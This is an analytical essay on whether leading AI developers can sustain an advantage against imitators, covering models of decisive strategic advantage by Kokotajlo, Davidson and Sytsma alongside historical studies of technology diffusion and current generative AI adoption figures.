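Copying can even help the innovator. Bessen and Maskin (2009), in *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation*, consider industries in which each product builds on the last, as the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 built on VisiCalc and Excel built on Lotus. An imitator takes some of the first firm's sales, but may make an improvement that the first firm can build on. The first firm can benefit only if entering the market costs money or takes time. Bessen and Maskin accept that if entry were free and copying instant, imitators would drive the inventor's revenue to zero. AI is bringing parts of the software industry closer to those conditions.

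### Where mistakes protect the leader

Cheap imitation matters less when customers can't afford an imitator's mistakes. *The Task Frontier Race* (2026), a theoretical paper about competition between AI systems, describes every task by two quantities. Its horizon, h, is the length of the chain of steps it requires, each depending on the ones before. Its fragility, f, is high when there is little chance to notice and correct an error before it does harm. An AI system succeeds with probability

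p = G_H(q_H − h) × G_F(q_F − f)

where q_H is its ability to handle long tasks and q_F its reliability on fragile ones. Each G is a probability that rises with the system's ability. Because the model multiplies the two, a system that plans well but makes serious errors still fails at fragile tasks.

Customers choose a cheaper follower over the leading system when it saves them more than its extra failures cost them. Suppose a task has 20 steps and is worth $100 if every step succeeds. The leader gets each step right 99% of the time and the follower 95%, but the follower costs $10 less. If a single error ruins the task, the leader completes it 82% of the time and the follower 36%. That difference is worth about $46, so the leader is the better buy. If instead each error is visible immediately and the system can retry each step twice, both complete the task more than 99.7% of the time. The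 difference is then worth only about 25 cents, far less than the $10 saved by choosing the follower.

The paper classes advertising copy and programming as forgiving tasks, and medical dosing, payments and drug discovery as fragile ones. It predicts that cheap systems will catch up fastest on long but forgiving work such as coding, where they can run tests and try again. Leaders should keep their advantage longest on work that is both long and fragile. The model is untested, but the same reasoning applies to copying discoveries. The first outside version of Google's compression method TurboQuant contained a bug that developers could fix easily, whereas a mistake in a rival drug could injure patients and end the project.

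Automatic tests, human review and the ability to undo an action make a fragile task more forgiving of mistakes, so a leader can lose the protection that fragility gave it even if the follower's model doesn't improve.

### Know-how, loyal customers and computing power

Much of what a successful team knows is tacit, meaning that its members can do it but have never written it down, so AI can't learn it from a paper or a patent. Boldrin and Levine note the irony of professors arguing that ideas spread at no cost when their own salaries depend on how hard ideas are to teach. Tacit knowledge would help explain why MiniMax and Z.ai still use most of their research computing for experiments. An AI system can sometimes make up for missing tacit knowledge by trying thousands of variations until one works. That is practical for software but much harder for a delicate laboratory procedure, so the objection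 that tacit knowledge slows copying is stronger in biology than in computing.

Customers may also stay with the original. Mandal and Sinha argue in *Defensible Moats for Vertical AI Application Companies in a New Competitive Landscape* that companies selling AI tools to lawyers can often swap one underlying model for another, and that competitors can reproduce their workflows. Connections to a client's old systems, proof of regulatory compliance, and years of the client's own data are harder to match. A financial adviser who changes record-keeping software may have to verify regulatory compliance again. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) adds that experience with one family of models makes it cheaper to adapt its later versions.

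This loyalty has limits, at least in the market for AI models themselves. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that newer rivals take four fifths of the market share that a leading model version loses to other products in its first year. The figure shows that many customers will switch, but it doesn't measure copying, because some of those rivals may be better.

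Computing power is a stronger barrier for results that take a lot of it to reproduce. Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up the difference for AI companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power. Even if a follower understood a new model on the day of its release, it might need three months to train its own, while the leader moved on. Leaders can also copy followers' ideas. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

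Followers can save some computing by training on the answers of a rival's model, a method often called distillation. Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation makes training several times more efficient, but less than ten times. Small copies also lose ability. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, answered 71.5% of questions correctly on GPQA, a difficult science test. A distilled model of nearly the same active size scored 62.1%, and one about 25 times smaller scored 33.8%.

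Others can check a mathematical proof or run a small program with little computing power, so scarce computing power does little to protect such results. Scarcity does more to protect the systems that produce them. Quanta Magazine reported that the ten mathematical advances OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026 came from Astra, a model the company had not yet released. Other researchers could build on the published results, but they could not rent Astra or train models on its answers.

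## The case that a short head start could become decisive

A company that keeps its best model to itself, as OpenAI at first did with Astra, could pull further ahead even while rivals copy its results, if the model also speeds up the company's research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other respects so large that one party could take over the world. Some researchers think a lead of months could be enough once AI makes progress fast. They rely on arguments and models rather than measurements. Most of their work concerns how soon rivals can match the leader, although a model from RAND, an American research organisation, also covers how widely each side uses AI.

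### Kokotajlo's argument

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) gave at least a 30% chance that one AI project would become able to take over the world, even though he accepted the AI researcher Paul Christiano's description of the future as "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". Many people who expected gradual progress in AI thought that no single project could get far ahead of the rest. In the Industrial Revolution, many countries advanced together while trade and theft spread their inventions.

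Kokotajlo, who admits to being no historian, begins with the belief that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and newer ships made those steamships obsolete a decade or so later. One ship of the new kind could have beaten an entire fleet of the old kind. No country took over the world this way because none was 30 years ahead of all the others.

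If progress runs ten times faster than it did then, three years bring as much change as 30 years used to. If it runs 100 times faster, that much change takes 0.3 years, or less than four months. Kokotajlo considers a one-year lead normal among technology projects today.

The leader would also have to keep its lead. Kokotajlo points out that it could do so without inventing more than the rest of the world combined, because it can use everything others publish while withholding its own discoveries. Suppose the world has published 1,000 ideas, the leader has 50 secret ones, and ten rivals have 20 secret ones each. The rivals hold 200 secrets in total, but each can use only 1,020 ideas, while the leader can use 1,050.

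Secrets get out through leaks, spies and sales. Kokotajlo doubts that leaks and spying would speed up 10 to 100 times along with research, since they depend on people and institutions that would change much less. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, and still needed four more years to build its own. The leader also wouldn't have to sell its discoveries at once, because investors or a government could support it. The AI company DeepMind had lost money for years at its parent company's expense. England tried to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed, but Kokotajlo thinks that secrets leak far more from a whole economy than from a single project.

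In Kokotajlo's sketch of how this might happen, the leader's advantage shrinks from a year to six months as some secrets leak. The article equates six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but its own multipliers give only 5 to 50. Six months would equal 30 years only if progress ran 60 times faster, which is in the upper half of Christiano's range.

The followers could also pool their research. Kokotajlo replies that this would be hard because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face, and that a successful coalition would be another project with a decisive lead. Pooling becomes easier as AI systems do more of the research, because they can exchange notes as easily as code.

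### A lead in ideas and a lead in years

In January 2021 Kokotajlo withdrew a key part of this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. The original argument had confused a lead measured in withheld ideas with a lead measured in the years a follower needs to catch up. If the leader withholds a fixed number of ideas, followers need less time to catch up as everyone's progress speeds up.

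| Ideas a follower gains each year | Lead in time from 30 withheld ideas | Withheld ideas needed for a three-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 years | 30 |
| 100 | 0.3 years | 300 |
| 1,000 | 11 days | 3,000 |

The 2019 argument relied on the assumption that a lead of up to three years at today's pace could survive the speed-up. This is harder than it sounds because, as the table shows, a leader must build up ten times as many secrets to stay three years ahead when progress becomes ten times faster.

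A short head start might become decisive if nobody published anything. Suppose each project's stock of ideas doubles every year, and the leader has 200 ideas when the follower has 100, which puts the follower one year behind. Three years later they have 1,600 and 800. The gap has grown from 100 ideas to 800, but the follower is still one year behind. Kokotajlo compares the two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car passes each point three seconds after the first.

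Published research breaks this pattern. Kokotajlo considers a leader that gets 90% of its new ideas from public work, which acts like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. Suppose the leader is 30 ideas ahead, and each side gains nine public ideas a year and finds one of its own. The leader is then three years ahead. If progress speeds up tenfold, each side gains 90 public ideas a year and finds ten, so the same 30 ideas amount to a lead of only 0.3 years. Even if the follower stopped finding anything itself, the leader would be only 40 ideas ahead after a year, and the follower could gain that many from public work in a little over five months. At that rate, the leader would need another 23 years to restore its three-year lead.

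Kokotajlo concluded that the more projects share in the progress, the less likely a decisive advantage is, which is close to the opposite of the original claim. The correction matters less if one company does much of the work. Kokotajlo guessed that a corporation with 30% of the strategically relevant research when a period of rapid progress began would probably gain a decisive advantage.

A commenter asked whether power depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". If power does depend on the lead in ideas, a general speed-up makes no difference by itself. Suppose a 30-year lead at ten ideas a year was once decisive. The leader then needs 300 withheld ideas, and a project with 30 is 270 short, however fast the field moves. Faster progress helps the leader only if the leader accumulates secrets faster than rivals learn them.

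### Growth that feeds on itself

A constant lead in time can still give the leader an enormous advantage if growth keeps accelerating. Tom Davidson applies this to whole countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). At present, more output doesn't quickly produce more workers. With artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a person can, a country could spend its output on more AI labour, which would produce more output and pay for still more labour. Davidson writes a country's output after t years as

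Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its output at the start and k sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. Larger economies grow faster under this formula. The table takes two countries with outputs of 2 and 1, and sets k at 0.02.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Follower's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 25 years |
| 20 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 | 25 years |
| 24 | 50 | 1.9 | 26 | 25 years |

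The follower goes through the same stages as the leader, 25 years later. The lead stays the same length in years, but the leader's economy grows from twice the size of the follower's to 26 times its size. The formula gives the leader infinite output in year 25, so it can describe only a limited period of growth.

Trade makes it harder for a single country to outgrow the rest of the world. If the other countries trade freely, they grow as one large economy, and the leader can outgrow them only by starting with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks AI could plausibly raise its share above half, and notes that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

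Davidson finds the objection that technology would spread to other countries more convincing. Other countries can copy discoveries that the leader has to make itself. AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. Davidson's example is an American AI system teaching German workers to build robots in an existing German factory. The robots, and much of the knowledge of how to make them, would then be in Germany. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading, including preventing its own companies from making profitable sales abroad.

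### Does copying speed up too?

If a follower is a year behind because it still has ideas to find, faster research closes the gap sooner. But the follower may instead be waiting for something that research doesn't speed up, such as an employee changing jobs or a product going on sale. In that case, Kokotajlo's argument about leaks still holds after the correction.

Suppose the leader launches a new generation of a product every two years and rivals take a year to copy it, so they are half a generation behind. If AI makes the leader ten times faster, a new generation appears every 2.4 months. Rivals who still need a year to copy each one are now five generations behind. If copying also becomes ten times faster, they are half a generation behind, as before. If copying becomes only three times faster, they are about 1.7 generations behind.

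In a LessWrong forum discussion, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about which of these is likely. Kokotajlo argued that people leak, spy and take products apart at human speed, however fast the leader's AI works, and that once AI systems do the research, there may be no employees left with secrets to sell. Davidson replied that copying is a kind of design work in which the copier has clues to start from, so AI should speed it up at least as much as invention. Davidson also thought that publications and products had spread more knowledge than spies and hackers had.

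Davidson had assumed that both sides had similarly capable AI, while Kokotajlo had assumed that only the leader had capable AI. Kokotajlo accepted that copying would speed up almost as much as invention if everyone had equally good AI. Davidson accepted that a six-month delay could leave a follower's AI too weak to copy in time if progress was as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote.

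Davidson's assumption is currently closer to the facts. Followers can download open-weight models, which trail the best models by months, and can rent many of the leaders' models. Kokotajlo's case would be stronger if a leader stopped selling its best systems while using them to develop better ones, because followers would then have to copy with weaker tools.

Even a leader with far better AI might need other companies. Davidson gave the example of ASML, a Dutch firm with a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for making chips. ASML could refuse a poor offer from the leading AI company, wait six months and deal with the second-place company. Kokotajlo replied that the leader could buy ASML, hack it or build its own machines with parts from ASML's suppliers. Davidson expected building the machines to take many months, longer than the lead in question.

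### What a lead consists of

Whether a lead is growing can depend on the metric. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares AI developers who keep increasing their spending on computing with developers whose budgets stay fixed. Both groups benefit from better chips and methods, but those with growing budgets improve faster.

Suppose the AI systems of a leader and a follower both fail at 40% of tasks today, and the leader's failure rate halves every year while the follower's halves every two years. After two years they succeed at 90% and 80% of tasks, a gap of ten percentage points. After eight years they succeed at about 99.8% and 97.5%, a gap of only 2.3 points, but the leader's system now fails one sixteenth as often as the follower's, compared with half as often after two years.

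Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap must eventually close on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of tasks done correctly. On a measure without a limit, the gap closes only if the measure rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. In base 10, this double logarithm rises only from 1 to 2 as computing power grows from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰ operations.

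The proof supports different forecasts for different uses of AI. A programmer who checks an AI system's work every few hours will eventually gain almost nothing from a better model, because the cheaper one will rarely make mistakes between checks. A programmer who wants to hand over increasingly long projects will keep paying for the best model. A lead could become decisive only in work where extra ability continues to matter. Research may be such work, since harder problems remain after someone solves the easy ones.

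*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) offers some evidence on how much of a lead in AI comes from secrets. It compares 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 by their scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and estimates how much of each difference in score came from computing power, methods shared by the whole field, the particular company, or the particular model.

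Some companies had valuable private methods. One company needed only about a sixtieth of the computing power that small developers needed for the same score. Shared methods made training 7.5 times more efficient over the period. Both effects were small compared with the growth in computing power, which rose nearly 5,000-fold for the best models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of the best models' performance to computing power.

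This finding doesn't fit Kokotajlo's model well, because the model separates public ideas from secret ones and a chip is neither. It weakens the claim that leaders can get ahead by withholding ideas, but it also suggests that a lead may be hard to erase even when ideas spread freely. The data end in March 2025, before AI did much AI research, so private methods may matter more now.

### RAND's model of a lead that feeds on itself

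*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models a contest between two economic blocs with AGI, in which hardware matters as well as ideas. A decisive economic advantage is a self-reinforcing lead that eventually becomes too large for the follower to close. It need not bring military power or world domination. The model tracks three gaps between the blocs: how good their AI technology is, how widely they have deployed it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the blocs, so 0 means parity and 1 means the leader is about 2.7 times ahead.

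Three equations, simplified here by leaving out the leader's temporary starting advantages, give the rate at which each gap changes:

technology: β × (deployment gap) − a × (technology gap)

deployment: ρ × (technology gap) − b × (deployment gap) − a penalty if deployment exceeds what the hardware can support

hardware: μ × (income gap) − c × (hardware gap)

The decay rates a, b and c represent followers copying technology, customers adopting rival systems and competitors building their own data centres. The other letters represent forces that widen the gaps. β is how much the leader learns from deploying its AI, ρ is how much better technology increases deployment, and μ is how much extra income the leader turns into hardware.

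Suppose for now that hardware is plentiful. A technology gap of 1 can sustain a deployment gap of ρ/b, because at that size growth and decay cancel out. A deployment gap of that size can in turn sustain a technology gap of (β/a) × (ρ/b). If the result is larger than 1, the lead has grown by going round the loop. It then keeps growing, even though each gap would shrink if left to itself. The condition for this is

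β × ρ > a × b

Sytsma gives several sets of illustrative values, including the three below.

| Set of values | β | ρ | a | b | β × ρ | a × b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.0625 |
| Development flywheel | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Stable gap | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.0225 |

In the "scaling wall" case, the leader learns little from deployment and followers catch up quickly, so the gaps close. In the "development flywheel" case, the loop is about 20 times stronger than decay, and the gaps widen even without AI that improves itself.

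The "stable gap" case also meets the condition for divergence, despite its name. The gap stays bounded only because the leader lacks the hardware to deploy all the AI it would like to. With that shortage, divergence requires β × μ to exceed a × (c − μ). When μ is 0.05 and c is 0.15, the two sides are 0.010 and 0.015, so the gap shrinks. Once the starting advantages have faded, the equations imply that it halves only about every 32 years.

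A shortage of hardware can also protect the leader. In the "development flywheel" case, μ is 0.1 and c is 0.2, so the two sides are 0.09 and 0.02. The leader earns more, builds more data centres, learns from running more AI and earns more again. The follower may know exactly how the leader's technology works but be unable to afford the hardware to use it.

Technology can also reinforce itself directly if better AI speeds up AI research. The decay rate a is then negative, and the technology gap widens even without deployment. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion. In the model, it always leads to divergence because nothing else is strong enough to reverse it.

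### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. The leader's starting advantage lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. Investment responded quickly to higher productivity in half the runs and slowly in the other half. The table gives the results after 20 years for the shortest and longest head starts.

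| Head start | Investment | Gap closes | Gap widens but stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

The gap closed in only 20 to 24% of the model's runs, whatever the length of the head start. In 39 to 62% of runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. Starting from equal incomes, the leader's would have to grow about 26% a year faster for 20 years to produce a gap that large. When investment was fast, a head start eight times as long raised the share of runs reaching this 100-fold gap from 46% to 62%. A longer head start put the leader further ahead but hardly changed how often the gap widened. Even a three-month lead can become decisive in this model if the feedback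 is strong enough.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% had self-reinforcing technology. Of the other 82, 80 reached the gap mainly by reinvesting income in hardware. Sytsma's online summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to reach the gap of about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 without it.

Sytsma then let the follower respond once the leader's income was five times the follower's. The response limited the leader's access to advanced chips and aimed to slow its construction of infrastructure. At full strength, the response prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the runs without self-reinforcing technology but in only 12% of those with it. Acting earlier worked better in both cases, particularly in the runs with self-reinforcing technology.

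Governments that believe a short head start could become decisive have a reason to act before they know whether a lead is growing. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that expecting an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage could itself drive countries into a dangerous race. They recommend making the AI ecosystem more resilient instead.

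### How much the assumptions decide

The share of runs with a 100-fold gap depends heavily on the range Sytsma chose for the technology feedback (−a in the equations above), so it should not be read as a probability. Sytsma drew the feedback evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Technology reinforces itself when the value is above zero, which happens in five-eighths of draws, or about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs. All of those runs must diverge. More than half of the remaining 1,500 or so converged.

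The 100-fold gaps are even more concentrated in the runs with self-reinforcing technology, occurring in about 78% of them and about 5% of the others. If self-reinforcing technology had appeared in a tenth of the runs instead of five-eighths, with everything else the same, only about 13% of all runs would have reached a 100-fold gap. Someone who doubts that AI can speed up its own development for long should therefore find the simulations much less alarming than someone who expects it to.

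These figures are hard to reconcile with Sytsma's statement in the online summary that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions". A widening gap may not require them, but the divergent runs that stayed below 100-fold ended with the leader's income only about 30% higher on average. Larger income differences between countries are common. The simulations show that a lead can grow without self-improving AI, but they give little reason to expect it to become overwhelming.

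The top of the range, 0.50, is also questionable. Sytsma derived it from an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times faster, and assumed that only the leader would automate. If the follower also automated a few months later, the leader would lose much of its speed advantage. Sytsma allows for some copying by counting only a quarter of the speed-up as a lasting gap, but chose that fraction for simplicity.

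Another problem is that the estimate describes a difference in growth rates, which would widen the gap by about the same amount each year, but the model's equations multiply the existing gap by this number. The two approaches agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Below that level, the leader gains less in the model than the estimate implies. Above it, the leader gains more, and the excess grows as the gap widens, which helps produce the most extreme results.

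Sytsma's report acknowledges that real feedback may not stay constant. Imitation might become more rewarding as the gap grows, because a follower far behind has more to copy. In that case, a gap that grows without limit in the model could in reality settle at a very large but finite size.

Sytsma also assumes that AGI can replace human workers completely, though he finds in an appendix that a decisive advantage remains possible without this. He assumes that companies can deploy AGI reliably, without misuse or loss of control. The model treats hardware as a single quantity, so a shortage of electricity has the same effect as a shortage of chips. It has no separate equations for the slow trials and physical tasks that limit progress in Benjamin Jones's model of research. Sytsma presents the results as a study of how feedback works under idealised conditions, and warns against reading them as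 forecasts.

The model also has only two blocs and no explicit trade, so a follower cannot recover by allying with a third country, buying chips from a neutral supplier or renting the leader's AI. Sytsma notes that trade could narrow the gap, but could also widen it, because a follower that imports AI services may have less reason to develop its own.

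## How fast past technologies spread

Sytsma's simulations cover 20 years, which for most of the past two centuries was too short for a new technology to reach the average country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated when 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, arrived in 166 countries, and found an average adoption lag of 45 years. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended this work for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. It covered 31 technologies and 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years.

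Both studies measure when a technology arrived in one country after another, which is a late step in its spread. Neither has data on how soon firms copied their rivals.

### Inferring a lag from a usage curve

Historical records seldom show when a technology first entered service in each country. Economists therefore work backwards from the amount in use each year, such as the tonnage of steamships or the number of telephones. An earlier version of the first study, Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2008), sets out the method. It assumes that use grows quickly just after a technology arrives, while the country is taking up more and more versions of it, and then slows. After an adjustment for the size and income of the economy, use in year t follows

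log of use = a + b × t + c × ln(t − T)

where T is the year the technology arrived and a sets how much of it the country uses. Steady growth (b) and the strength of the early spurt (c) are the same for every country, and come from American data.

Suppose c is 1, and compare two countries in 1920, one of which adopted a technology in 1910 and the other in 1880. Over the next ten years, t − T rises from 10 to 20 in the country that adopted in 1910, so the last term doubles its use. In the other country, t − T rises from 40 to 50, which adds only 25%, so the later adopter has the steeper curve. An economist can estimate T from how the curve bends, even if the data begin some years after adoption.

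For steam and motor ships, the method puts adoption at 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. Comin and Hobijn date the steamship from an American patent of 1788, so the lag was 25 years in the United States and 171 in Nigeria.

The method often fails. Comin and Hobijn discarded about a third of their estimates, and Fink and colleagues discarded 43% of theirs, because the estimates were imprecise or implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention. Wars and decolonisation also distort usage curves. Japan lost almost its whole merchant fleet in the Second World War, and the model explains only 14% of the variation in its tonnage. The estimate for any one country is therefore rough. Averages over dozens of countries are more reliable, although they leave out the places where the method didn't work.

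### From steamships to 4G

The table gives some of Fink and colleagues' averages, with the event that counts as the invention.

| Technology | Event that starts the clock | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | First American steamboat patent, 1788 | 119 years |
| Passenger railways | First regular service, 1825 | 78 years |
| Telephone | Bell's invention, 1876 | 51 years |
| Electricity | First commercial power station, 1882 | 49 years |
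| Cars | Daimler's petrol vehicle, 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | Silicon cell at Bell Labs, 1954 | 56 years |
| Cellphones | First call, 1973 | 14 years |
| Electric cars | General Motors prototype, 1973 | 37 years |
| Internet | Introduction of its basic protocol, 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | Commercial launch in Norway, 2009 | 2 years |

The paper's abstract gives a 15-year lag for technologies invented since 2000, which doesn't match the paper's estimates of 7 years for 3G and 2 years for 4G.

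Newer technologies have generally reached countries sooner after their invention. Comin and Hobijn found that a technology invented ten years later than another reached countries 4.3 years faster on average. The trend was about as steep before 1950 as after it, so computers and recent globalisation can't fully explain it. Fink and colleagues put the decline in the lag at about 1.1% for each later year of invention, which halves the lag roughly every 62 years.

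Solar power and electric cars took far longer to spread than other inventions of their time. WIPO's *How do new technologies diffuse?*, a report chapter based on the same estimates, explains that electric cars needed charging networks and extra grid capacity, and that governments began to subsidise them only recently. In Fink and colleagues' data, differences between technologies account for 58% of the variation in lags and differences between countries for 28%, so a technology's requirements seem to matter more than the country adopting it.

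Countries can still change their lags a great deal. Japan was far behind the West before the Meiji restoration began its industrialisation in 1867, and its lag for steamships was as long as Latin America's. It kept pace with other industrial countries on technologies invented later in the nineteenth century, and was often among the first to adopt those of the twentieth. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan caught up similarly after 1950. Comin and Hobijn did not test what caused these changes, but they fit the reply that institutional delays are not fixed.

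The gap between the first and last countries to adopt a technology has also shrunk. Comin and Hobijn estimate that the United States adopted steamships about 117 years before the average sub-Saharan country in their sample, though their data on ships covered only three countries in that region. For cellphones, the gap was about seven years.

Another way to measure how countries catch up is to track how much of a technology they use per person. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) does this for about 115 technologies. France reached the United States' 1910 level of telephones per person in 1955, and India reached it in about 2000. Gaps like these closed at a median rate of about 2% a year for technologies invented before 1925, 5.5% for those invented from 1925 to 1950, and about 6% for later ones. Half of a gap closes in 35 years at 2% a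 year and in 12 years at 6%.

These studies all share much of their data, but *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries* (Greene, Gidden and colleagues, 2026) uses a different collection. It measures how long a technology takes to rise along its S-shaped curve from 10% to 90% of its eventual ceiling in a country. This typically took 44 years for the oldest technology in the data, which came to market in 1743, and 7.2 years for the newest, which came to market in 2011. Small, cheap and simple technologies spread fastest, but newer technologies still spread faster when Greene and colleagues held size, materials or lifetime constant, one at a time. This is good evidence that the acceleration is real, because the measure does not depend on choosing an invention date.

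The S-shaped curve describes the number of adopters better than the amount of use. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that when they measured how much each country used a technology, growth in use usually didn't follow an S-curve.

### Early arrival, little use

A country can get a technology early and never use much of it. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) separated when a technology arrives from how much it is used, for 25 technologies in 139 countries. They compared 17 rich countries, which they call Western although the group includes Japan, with the rest of the world. For each year later that a technology was invented, the lag between its invention and its arrival was 0.76% shorter in the Western group and 1.06% shorter elsewhere, so the rest of the world was catching up in how soon it got new technologies.

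The gap in intensity of use widened instead. For each year later a technology was invented, non-Western countries' use of it relative to Western countries' fell by 0.5%. On Comin and Mestieri's trend line, non-Western countries used a technology invented in 1820 about 55% as intensively as Western countries did, and one invented in 1920 only 33% as intensively.

Comin and Mestieri give an overall average of 47%, which seems to include the Western countries themselves at about 100% each. Without those countries, the average in their data is about 36%. Fink and colleagues' headline figure of 53% appears to have the same problem, and elsewhere in the paper they put developing economies at 44%.

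This widening gap is consistent with the faster catching up that Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found. They tracked how lagging countries make up ground as each technology ages, whereas Comin and Mestieri estimated the gap that remains in the long run, which is wider for newer technologies.

Differences in how technology spread may have had a large effect on incomes. The ratio of average income in the Western group to that in the rest of the world rose almost fourfold, from 1.9 in 1820 to 7.2 in 2000. In Comin and Mestieri's model, changes in the spread of technology would by themselves have increased the ratio 2.9-fold. Differences in when technologies arrived caused much of this increase in the nineteenth century, and differences in how intensively they were used caused much of it in the twentieth. Faster arrival therefore does not guarantee that followers catch up economically.

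Fink and colleagues report that the gap in intensity has started to close for technologies invented since 1990. Their evidence comes from three generations of mobile network, where they estimate intensity in developing economies at 110%, 98% and 135% of the level in advanced ones. These figures are based on everyone who lives within reach of a signal, including people without a phone. The same calculation for cellphones, based on users, gives 43%. The gap may be closing in network coverage, but the network data are weak evidence that it is closing in use.

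### Generative AI

People in virtually every country had tried ChatGPT within days of its release in November 2022, according to WIPO. They could reach it over the internet, on devices they already owned. In ChatGPT's first month, the American share of traffic to generative AI services fell from more than 70% to about 25%. WIPO left generative AI out of its adoption lag estimates because those estimates require many years of data. The lag would be close to zero if measured from ChatGPT's release, but about five years if measured from 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

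Wide use is taking longer. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimated that 17.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used generative AI in the first quarter of the year, up from 16.3% in the previous period. Microsoft's estimate rose to 18.8% in the second quarter, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The share was 33.0% in the United States and 64.3% in Singapore, which ranked second to the United Arab Emirates.

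If the world figure kept rising by one percentage point a quarter, it would reach half of working-age people in early 2034, a little over 11 years after ChatGPT's release. Growth could well be faster, since S-shaped curves are steepest in the middle.

Whether poor countries are falling behind in AI use depends on the measure. Campus Technology's *Global AI Use Rises as Adoption Gap Continues to Widen* (2026) puts first-quarter AI use at 27.5% in the Global North, broadly the richer countries, and 15.4% in the Global South, rising to 28.8% and 16.2% in the second quarter. The gap grew from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points, but the North's share remained about 1.8 times the South's.

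These figures count anyone who has used a tool, however little. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that Microsoft sets no minimum time spent on AI tools. The figures can also miss people who depend heavily on AI. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) explains that they cover selected websites and apps but not AI built into office or business software. Coverage of Russia, Iran and parts of China is poor.

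People rely on a tool if their work would suffer without it. Hours of use are a better guide to this than the number of users, and the American figures from 2024 showed how much the two can differ. Counts of firms have the same weakness. WIPO points out that a 50% adoption rate among firms is a poor guide to economic impact if most of them use the technology minimally. A bank that gives a chatbot to 20 staff for a trial and a bank that can't process loans when its AI system is down both count as adopters.

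### From past technologies to AI-enabled discoveries

ChatGPT's quick spread is a poor guide to how fast a discovery made with AI's help will spread. A battery that AI helped to design would still need factories, suppliers and safety tests, so it would probably spread more like the solar cell than like ChatGPT. A new algorithm, however, can spread over existing networks, as ChatGPT did. Because speed depends so much on the type of technology, an average lag for "AI-enabled discoveries" would mean little unless drugs and software were measured separately.

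The historical samples also consist of successful technologies. Comin and Mestieri chose major technologies with good data in both rich and poor countries, and Greene and colleagues acknowledge that their collection favours products that succeeded. Most discoveries never spread as widely as the railway or the telephone, so the 41-year average is the lag for successful technologies and does not measure the chance of success. If AI produces many more candidates of mixed quality, that chance could fall while the lag for successful technologies keeps shrinking.

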